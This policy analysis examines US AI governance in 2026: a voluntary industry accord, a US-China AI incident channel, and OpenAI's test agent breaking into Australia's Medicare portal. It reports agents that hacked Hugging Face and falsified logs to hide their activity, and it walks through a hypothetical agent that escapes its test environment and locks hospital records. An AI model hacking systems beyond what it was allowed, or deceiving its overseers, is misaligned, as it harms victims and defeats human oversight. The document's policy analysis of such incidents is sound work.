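The administration's main reason is competition with China. Trump argues that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because falling behind would make it harder for the United States to deal with the dangers, particularly those from its adversaries. Vance spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

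This argument works against rules that would delay development a lot, but it is less convincing against a law that only required the controls in the Accord. The signatories have already agreed to pay for those controls, so such a law would probably not slow them down much. It would mainly affect American developers that did not sign.

Trump's second reason is that the police and prosecutors can already deal with people who misuse AI, and he asked for more such prosecutions in his June order. This is a fair point about misuse, but the incidents that led to the Accord were different. When a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, perhaps nobody at the developer intended it, and American hacking law generally requires intent. Prosecution also comes after the damage, while the Accord's controls are meant to prevent it.

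Speed is a better argument for a voluntary agreement. The companies set deadlines that fall about four months after the signing, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Companies can also change an internal standard faster than Congress can amend a statute, which matters because nobody knows yet which controls work best on agents.

The obvious objection to the Accord is that nothing enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding", but a Newsweek commentary, summarised by Newsroom America, replied that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. The promises are easy to keep under public scrutiny, but they will matter most when an auditor finds a serious problem shortly before a release and a competitor is about to launch a similar model. The company would then have strong reasons to overrule the auditor, and the public might never find out. American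 voters seem to want something firmer, since 71 percent of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred stricter guardrails.

The government has some indirect ways to pressure companies. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is a member of the Force, can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would risk legal action. The commission would find it much harder to act against a company that simply announced it was leaving the Accord.

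Supporters can reply that the Accord may become binding later. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology changes, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering this. Trying out controls before writing them into law makes some sense. Companies that had already paid for the controls might also want Congress to impose the same costs on their rivals.

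But "may" commits nobody, and the Accord does not say whether a missed deadline, another serious incident or something else would trigger a law. Any law would have to get through Congress, and the companies would have written most of the standards it codified. The reply would be much stronger if the Force recommended legislation in its report, or at least said what failure by the companies would justify it.

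### What other governments get from it

Other countries would benefit from the Accord if it worked, because people abroad use the same American models, and controls that stop an agent from hacking protect computers abroad as well as in the United States. Diplomats can also be more specific about what phrases such as "industry-led voluntary measures" mean. The United States endorsed that language in New Delhi in February, before these companies had agreed on any common controls.

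Foreign officials could also use the four layers. A health ministry buying an American system could ask to see the latest audit, or make seeing it a condition of the contract. EU law already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, so companies could use some of the same staff and tests for the four layers. The difference is that the EU can fine a company that fails to comply.

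The Accord itself gives foreign governments no rights. They cannot see the audits or choose the auditors, and the signatories did not promise to warn them about incidents. If an American model broke into a Brazilian bank, the bank might not learn the cause unless it investigated the attack or the developer chose to tell it. The Accord also does not apply to Chinese developers, or to American ones that have not signed.

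The June order gives foreigners few assurances either. Its examples of organisations that need better cyber defences are American, and it is unclear under the order whether a foreign bank or power company could be a trusted partner with early access to a model. The G7 leaders discussed such access in Evian two weeks later but did not settle the question. Until Washington decides, an ally's best chance of early access is probably to ask the developer, which is expected under the order to choose partners with the US government.

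## Talks with China on AI incidents and military use

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a direct channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. This promised China something close to a right to be warned when an American model causes damage abroad. The White House Accord, which Trump signed four days later, gives foreign governments no such right.

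The talks are based on the idea that the two leading AI powers should deal with shared dangers directly while they compete. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the idea's main American advocate. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences but had to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

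Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, called the talks an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and repeated that China wants the UN to have the central role in global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing may therefore see the talks as a step towards the kind of global system that Washington hopes to avoid.

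### The meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their May meeting in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had not held such talks since they met in Geneva in 2024. Bessent said that month that the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which include terrorists and criminal gangs, and that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks.

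The talks took about four months. Quartz (2026) reported that in July the US and Chinese governments still had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. One of its sources expected Beijing to spend a month deciding which ministries to send. China wanted technical exchanges rather than political ones.

AI came up during four days of trade talks in New York and Washington, from 20 to 23 September, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", a stock phrase that reveals little. Infostart's Hungarian report *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) adds that the two governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough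 to affect national security.

Before Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi sounded less content with the status quo. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that he said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and urged them to prevent its misuse and stop guarding against each other.

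Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit. Their meeting lasted about an hour and extended into an unplanned lunch, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The US rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres took effect the same day, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. Xi still called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times (2026).

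Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he had previously argued that regulation would help China win. He was also under pressure at home over technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. But at the same press conference he also said "Whoever wins SI wins", a remark that Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes from CBS News. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the Global Times article, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly and keep its technological lead, which also fairly describes Bessent's position.

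### Why Treasury leads, and what State does

Treasury is a surprising choice to lead because it has no laboratory for testing AI models and no authority over weapons, but Bessent already met regularly with a Chinese counterpart. China's Commerce Ministry said on 28 September that Bessent and He would establish the AI dialogue under the existing mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The September trade talks were the eighth round. A separate AI forum would have needed its own negotiators and timetable, and the two governments had taken all summer to decide who should attend a single meeting.

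The Biden administration put the National Security Council and the State Department in charge of AI talks with China in 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel and the State Department post behind it both ended with the change of president. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated those talks largely as a way to stabilise the overall relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans saw them as specialised work on security risks. The Trump administration has moved closer to the Chinese approach by linking AI to trade.

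Bessent also has influence at home. He takes a harder line on China than Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who favours selling it chips, and BIS credited Treasury with helping to write the November rule. He can probably defend talks with Beijing to Congress more easily than someone critics already consider too friendly to China. The disadvantage is that Chinese officials have to discuss shared dangers with a man who is helping to restrict their access to chips.

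Linking the AI talks to trade also makes them less stable. The current tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could stop the AI talks. Treasury will also need help from other agencies. NIST's testing centre knows how to evaluate models, the NSA knows how models hack, and the Pentagon would have to carry out any promise about military decisions.

The State Department's role is less clear. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Bessent both sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both their departments had helped draft the latest chip restrictions. But China's Commerce Ministry named only Bessent as the American lead on the dialogue. State's arms control side, under Thomas DiNanno, would be the natural choice to handle talks on military AI and the dialogue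 on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen. If State took up those subjects while Treasury handled incidents, both departments might try to take charge of an accident involving a military computer, or each might leave it to the other.

### The September texts compared

The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant lines. A day later, Xinhua published the Chinese account, a list of eight results, as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

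| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
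| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The commitments are nearly identical apart from the vocabulary. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his new term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Beijing has kept using "AI".

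The difference could matter if Congress adopted a legal definition limited to the most advanced systems. An American official might then decide that an accident with an older model was not an "SI incident" and did not need reporting, while a Chinese official reading "AI incident" would expect a call.

The dates also differ slightly. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. China's Commerce Ministry then used a third version, "before the end of November", which suggests that the differences in wording were not deliberate. A more notable difference is that the White House described the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese list described an agreement to create it.

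### Whether the dialogue has met

A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's phrase "next exchange" also implies an earlier one. Yet Yeni Şafak reports that the administration described the November talks as inaugural. Perhaps the Americans regarded the September conversation as preparation.

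It is less certain whether a November session took place. The Korea Times wrote that the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that this meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session between officials by early December.

The Board of Trade, another body that Trump and Xi set up this year, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it within a week. The ministry would probably have announced an AI session too. Most likely, officials discussed AI once in September, and the two presidents discussed it for part of an hour in November.

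### What is agreed and what is only expected

Officials have attached several other ideas to the dialogue since September, and press reports sometimes treat them all as settled.

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed | Both governments' September texts |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no start date | Both governments' September texts |
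| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Agreed in principle, still to be concluded | Chinese text of September |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected | Bessent's speech, 10 November |
| "Joint guardrails" | Announced without details | Trump's press conference, 20 November |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | Claimed by one side | Bessent's interview, 20 November |

The memorandum covers crises between the armed forces in general, such as a collision at sea. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments wanted to speed up work on communications for such crises. The memorandum could help in an AI emergency involving military forces, but China listed it separately from the AI dialogue.

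Bessent said in his speech that the two governments had agreed to the incident channel but only "expect" to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Tsinghua scholar who recommends something similar, along with joint exercises and talks to agree on terms. She considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic.

The two countries could exchange testing methods without handing over any models. Chinese testers could explain, for example, how they check whether an agent tries to leave its test environment, and Americans could try the same method on their own systems. Weapons tests would be harder to share, because a good set of questions about pathogens reveals what the testers consider dangerous. NIST's centre would also have to cooperate with Chinese institutions while under orders to look for backdoors in Chinese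 models and ensure American dominance of standards.

### The claim about military decisions

Bessent made the most far-reaching claim after he returned from Shenzhen. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

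If the leaders did agree to this, they went well beyond Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Militaries use AI to sort intelligence, plan supplies, choose targets and steer drones. A promise to involve humans in all these decisions would affect everyday operations in both countries' militaries.

As far as the published record shows, no official text confirms it. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, as Chinese state media reported them, were about keeping AI in general under human control and did not mention armed forces. The declaration that Xi and Trump signed with Putin that day, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points cover UN reform, oil products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. Trump made his remark about guardrails on the same day as Bessent's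 interview, but he did not connect guardrails with weapons.

China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Beijing's account of the meeting also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), though these are among the most important subjects between the two countries. Xi may have agreed to the principle in conversation but preferred not to publish it. Or Bessent may have read a military meaning into Xi's familiar line about human control. On 10 November, Xi had already spoken of keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI, without limiting this to war.

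The wording would leave a lot of room for interpretation even if both governments published it. A commander who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision but exercises very little judgement. Taken literally, "always" would rule out missile defences that fire automatically because people react too slowly, and neither military is likely to give those up. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows for such cases. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons also makes it hard to predict how strictly its officials would read a promise to Beijing.

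The Shenzhen summit was a chance to put something narrower in writing. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, had proposed extending the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, according to AI Safety in China. Russia took part in the summit, and the three presidents were already promising to talk about nuclear risks. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" but did not add that a human must decide whether to start one.

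### A hospital in Chengdu

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the year's talks, and a hypothetical case can illustrate its use. In this case, an American company is training an agent that can use computers. The agent escapes its test environment, finds a flaw in the software of a hospital in Chengdu and locks the patient records. It is two in the morning in China and early afternoon in Washington. Doctors cannot see which drugs their patients are taking, and ambulances start going to other hospitals.

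Earlier incidents make this plausible. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

The US government first has to find out about the incident. The hospital knows that its computers have failed but not why, and only the company has the agent's records. Those records may be misleading, since the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even if the company works out what happened, the voluntary federal guidance on AI incidents does not require it to tell the government, and Congress has passed no general law that does. Treasury could therefore learn about the hospital from the news. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need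 domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents.

Next, officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Three possible thresholds would lead to different decisions. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country would be a likely trigger. Under that standard, Washington should call Beijing as soon as it learns of the break-in, even if the agent has done no damage. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Chengdu case would qualify, though perhaps only after patients were in danger. Under the national security standard that Infostart describes, the shutdown of one hospital might not qualify.

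A low threshold would produce so many calls that staff might start ignoring them, while a high one would reduce the number of calls but delay the warning until an incident had become a crisis. The governments could avoid some of this by sending minor cases in a weekly message and calling at once about anything that threatened lives.

In an AI incident, US officials would have to reach the right person in China, possibly in the middle of the night. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent knows Vice Premier He Lifeng, but technical questions, such as those about a hospital's software, would need to go to someone else. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who might work in existing safety institutions or new regulators. NIST's AI centre is the obvious American candidate, though it is small and has had trouble keeping a director. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says an incident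 affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders themselves, so the staff would need a way to bypass the normal chain of command.

The caller also has to know what to disclose. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, points out that the governments have not specified which incidents justify using the channel or what information they would share. Chinese engineers would want to know which flaw the agent used to protect other hospitals. But American hospitals may run the same software, and a description of the flaw would help anyone trying to attack them before they fixed it. The company also will not want to describe its unreleased model to a foreign government.

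The last step the agreement leaves undefined is the response. China could ask the company to shut the agent down, demand proof, or send its own investigators, and the agreement as published does not oblige either side to help or to wait before retaliating. Chinese officials might also doubt the explanation. Sisson divides incidents into accidents and deliberate attacks, but the two could look the same from Chengdu, and a government that had deliberately attacked a hospital would have good reason to call it an accident.

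The case is harder if the agent runs on a Chinese model. A criminal in a third country could download the model's weights, run it on rented computers and use it to attack a hospital in Ohio. The Chinese government might know nothing about the attack, and the developer could not switch the model off. It is unclear whether this would count as a Chinese incident or whom US officials should call.

### Would the channel build confidence?

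Supporters of the channel do not expect it to solve these problems at once. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a practice that makes each side's behaviour less alarming to the other. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic first goal is to discuss how each country sees the dangers and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

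The Chengdu case shows why even a limited channel might help. Without one, Chinese officials would see an attack on a hospital from American computers and have to guess at the motive. A prompt call, before they had traced the attack, would be some evidence of good faith, because a deliberate attacker would usually rather stay hidden. Each side's explanation of a large accident would be more believable the more often it had reported small ones honestly.

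There is also some precedent in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' navies and air forces have discussed safety since 1998. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing mechanism that draws on lessons from that agreement. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The incident channel has a narrow scope but so far no schedule.

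The same precedent also gives reason for doubt, because China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China has cut off communication when tension was high, which is when an accident would be most dangerous. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in such periods, but says its durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

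McGuire also said the limited results of September might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Governments in a close race have reason to hide their accidents, since a rival can learn from them what a government is working on and how well it controls the technology.

Other critics think talking mainly benefits China. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said after Shenzhen that the year's summits had achieved Xi's goal of dragging things out. His criticism applies better to trade than to AI. The United States is still waiting for China to buy most of the farm goods it promised, but Washington does not seem to have given up anything for the incident channel, and it tightened its chip controls the day the leaders met. If the channel never works, the main harm will be a false sense of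 security.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the US and Chinese governments establish a routine for communicating before they need it. During the Cold War, American and Soviet operators sent test messages over their hotline every hour to confirm that the equipment worked and that someone was there. US and Chinese officials could similarly practise communicating about an imaginary AI incident at a hospital, without first settling their dispute over chips.

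## The disputed points and the evidence on them

The administration and its critics both want frontier models tested and want the United States to stay ahead of China. They disagree about whether staying out of UN work helps Beijing, whether testers and company promises can deal with accidents abroad, whether talks between rivals make anyone safer, and how long the current policy will last.

### Does American absence let China write the rules?

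Wong and Fedasiuk list several Chinese plans for governing AI: the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a 2024 plan to help developing countries build AI capacity, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025. China also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Guterres attended the ceremony.

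Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. The news site Arab48 adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and 12 Asian members. Apparently no EU country joined, nor did Britain or Canada. The group is much smaller than the 117 countries that voted for the UN panel's members. Russia and Cuba also endorsed the New Delhi declaration that Washington supported, so joining the organization does not mean choosing China over the United States.

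Brazil and Indonesia are probably the most important members for this argument, because both are large democracies that American companies want as customers. Four months after the signing, the US Commerce Department listed both as countries with a higher risk of chips being diverted to unauthorized users, which gives them another reason to want a second supplier.

WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Under the agreement, it is to promote cooperation and global governance and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua reports these aims but mentions no duties for members and no power to make rules. Any binding rules the members agreed on later would not apply to non-member countries.

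Wong and Fedasiuk worry more about influence through technical standards. They argue that cheap Chinese models with published weights are spreading quickly and may bring Chinese standards with them, which would help Chinese exporters and raise costs for American ones. They also point out that Chinese ideas of safety include protecting the government. A Chinese state think tank has published a safety benchmark with a "sensitive politics" category covering territorial claims and historical issues. If another country adopted a similar test, an American model that discussed Taiwan freely might fail it.

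The White House has also made it easier for Beijing to look responsible. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (September 2026) described the administration and its allies as isolated in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. She noted that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

The administration's best answer is that countries choose chips and models on price and quality, regardless of who attends UN meetings. The Atlantic Council partly supports this, finding that China appeals to developing countries mainly through open-source technology. An American expert on the UN panel would not make those models less attractive. China also proposed its organisation before the United States had voted against any UN work on AI, so the vote cannot explain the proposal. But the Atlantic Council adds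 that Beijing has also built ties through UN diplomacy, for example by writing joint submissions with other governments for the Global Digital Compact.

The United States has probably lost some influence over UN texts by being absent, but the evidence that China is setting rules for other countries is still weak. The critics would have a much stronger case if Indonesia or Brazil required foreign developers to pass a Chinese test. If WAICO mostly runs training courses and its members keep buying American systems, the administration will have lost little by ignoring it.

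### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The administration relies on voluntary testing and company promises to keep frontier models under control. Its critics want the law to require companies to report incidents, including to victims abroad. An incident in Australia is the best evidence so far on who is right.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released after the breach. In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public page, without an account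 or password. It read parts of internal files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the incident may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The dates below are Australian, except the date of OpenAI's discovery.

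| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |
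| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account becomes public |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the discovery date and reports that 84 days passed between the breach and the email. For more than seven weeks of that time, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found out only because it was reviewing billions of old training and test runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

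The company then took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. It said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That is a poor excuse for a month's silence, because the portal was still online and someone else could have found the same flaw. Albanese also objected to the use of a public mailbox.

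A legal duty to report would have shortened only the second delay, between detecting the incident and reporting it. House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. If the same deadline had applied to reports to Australia, OpenAI would have had to notify it by about 13 August. To shorten the first delay, before detection, a company has to monitor its agents while they work, which is closer to the aim of the White House Accord's internal controls.

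The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email and rated the incident as low impact, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The agency's head of information security also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Victims may have reasons to keep an incident quiet, so a duty to tell the victim would not guarantee that the public found out.

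### Washington's part in the case

Information Age's account covers events up to 19 September and mentions no American agency. The other reports don't describe any US official warning the Australian government either. Someone may have done so privately, since the two countries' intelligence agencies work together closely. But the warning Australia acted on came from OpenAI, and no general federal law required the company to give it.

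The United States and Australia both belong to the International Network of testing institutes, but the network seems to have played no part either. Its members compare methods for testing models and have no duty to pass on warnings. Services Australia had not contacted Australia's institute until a minister's adviser asked about it. On 25 September, a day or so after Albanese spoke, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It apparently has no similar arrangement with Australia, its ally.

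Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that OpenAI found the breach itself and reported it, while the Australian government's systems had missed it for almost three months. The company also changed its practices within weeks. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately, even with partial information. It would also check its agents' test runs back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI offered in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents.

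One company made these promises, after a prime minister had criticised it in public. Kwon said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, which weakens the argument that a reporting law would be too burdensome, at least for a company of OpenAI's size. A smaller developer might find it harder to comply, but would also run fewer agents.

Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, wants tougher penalties to push companies to use safeguards, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. But a company that expects prosecution for an accident has a reason to say less about it. Australian officials thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken the law when its agent hacked a government portal, so the company may have been more open about that incident than it would be about a serious crime.

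The Australian government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. If the bill includes a reporting duty, researchers will be able to compare how quickly companies warn Australia and countries without such a duty. The bill will also test US policy, because Washington has already criticised Australia's rules for technology companies and the Commerce Department has told its testing centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation. OpenAI says it accepts a reporting duty, so US officials who opposed one would find it hard to argue that they were protecting the company.

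### Hotlines and accident agreements between rivals

Bessent thinks the United States and China can manage shared dangers while they compete. The main objection is that competition causes much of the danger by giving developers a reason to skip tests, and that talks do not change that. The Cold War offers some support for both views.

During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the next year. During the 1967 Middle East war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, and Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were on a rescue mission. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. A call about an escaped AI agent would likewise serve to prevent a misunderstanding.

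A 1971 agreement resembles the AI channel even more closely. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. In 1972 they signed a naval agreement under which officers met yearly to discuss dangerous manoeuvres at sea. These manoeuvres became less common, although both navies may have had other reasons to be more careful.

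The agreements reduced the risk that one side would misread the other, but they did little about the risks of building so many weapons so quickly. The arms race continued, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. The channel could help a lot if the main danger of AI is a misunderstood accident, but it will hardly help if the main danger is instead a developer releasing an unsafe model to beat a rival.

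Governments have also failed to report accidents when reporting was embarrassing. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within months, governments negotiated a binding convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders. The United States and China both joined. Yet when European monitors detected a radioactive cloud in 2017 and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, Russia denied responsibility.

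The convention is a useful model for Washington because it requires warnings without giving anyone control over how a country runs its reactors. It is harder to copy for AI. A government that hides a nuclear accident is likely to get caught because radiation drifts across borders and instruments can measure it, whereas a foreign hospital or ministry might never learn which AI model broke into its computers.

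The record with China is shorter and less encouraging. The American and Chinese presidents had a direct line from 1998, but when a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, and set up a hotline for disputes about cybercrime. Security companies saw less Chinese hacking for a while, though the decline had begun the year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

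The AI channel depends on private companies in a way that its predecessors did not. In June 2026 even OpenAI did not know where its agent had been, so no American official could have called Canberra about the breach that month, let alone Beijing. In 1967, by contrast, President Johnson knew where his aircraft were.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see new American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as tests of the improved relationship. Trump and Xi met as planned on the day the chip rule took effect, so the talks have survived one of these tests. It will be hard to prove that a channel has prevented a crisis, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. It is more practical to check whether both sides open the channel, answer practice calls and keep using it during the next serious dispute.

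### Bills, vetoes and the new Congress

The administration's AI policy consists almost entirely of executive orders, agency decisions and voluntary agreements. A new president could reverse most of it within days, as Trump did with Biden's main order. But Trump will control most of the country's diplomacy until his term ends in January 2029.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AsiaOne (2026), in *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, expects a sharp shift from a Congress that had mostly promoted AI development.

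Passing laws will be much harder than proposing them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* reports that Trump has repeatedly opposed mandatory federal restrictions on AI. According to National Law Review, hearings and demands for documents are therefore likely to come first, and bipartisan measures such as chip controls have the best chance of becoming law.

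A law to make NIST's testing centre permanent could also pass. The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June 2026, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) dates the vote to the 25th. The bill would provide $20 million a year, twice what the centre received in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, who now hopes to chair it, said she would have supported the amendment.

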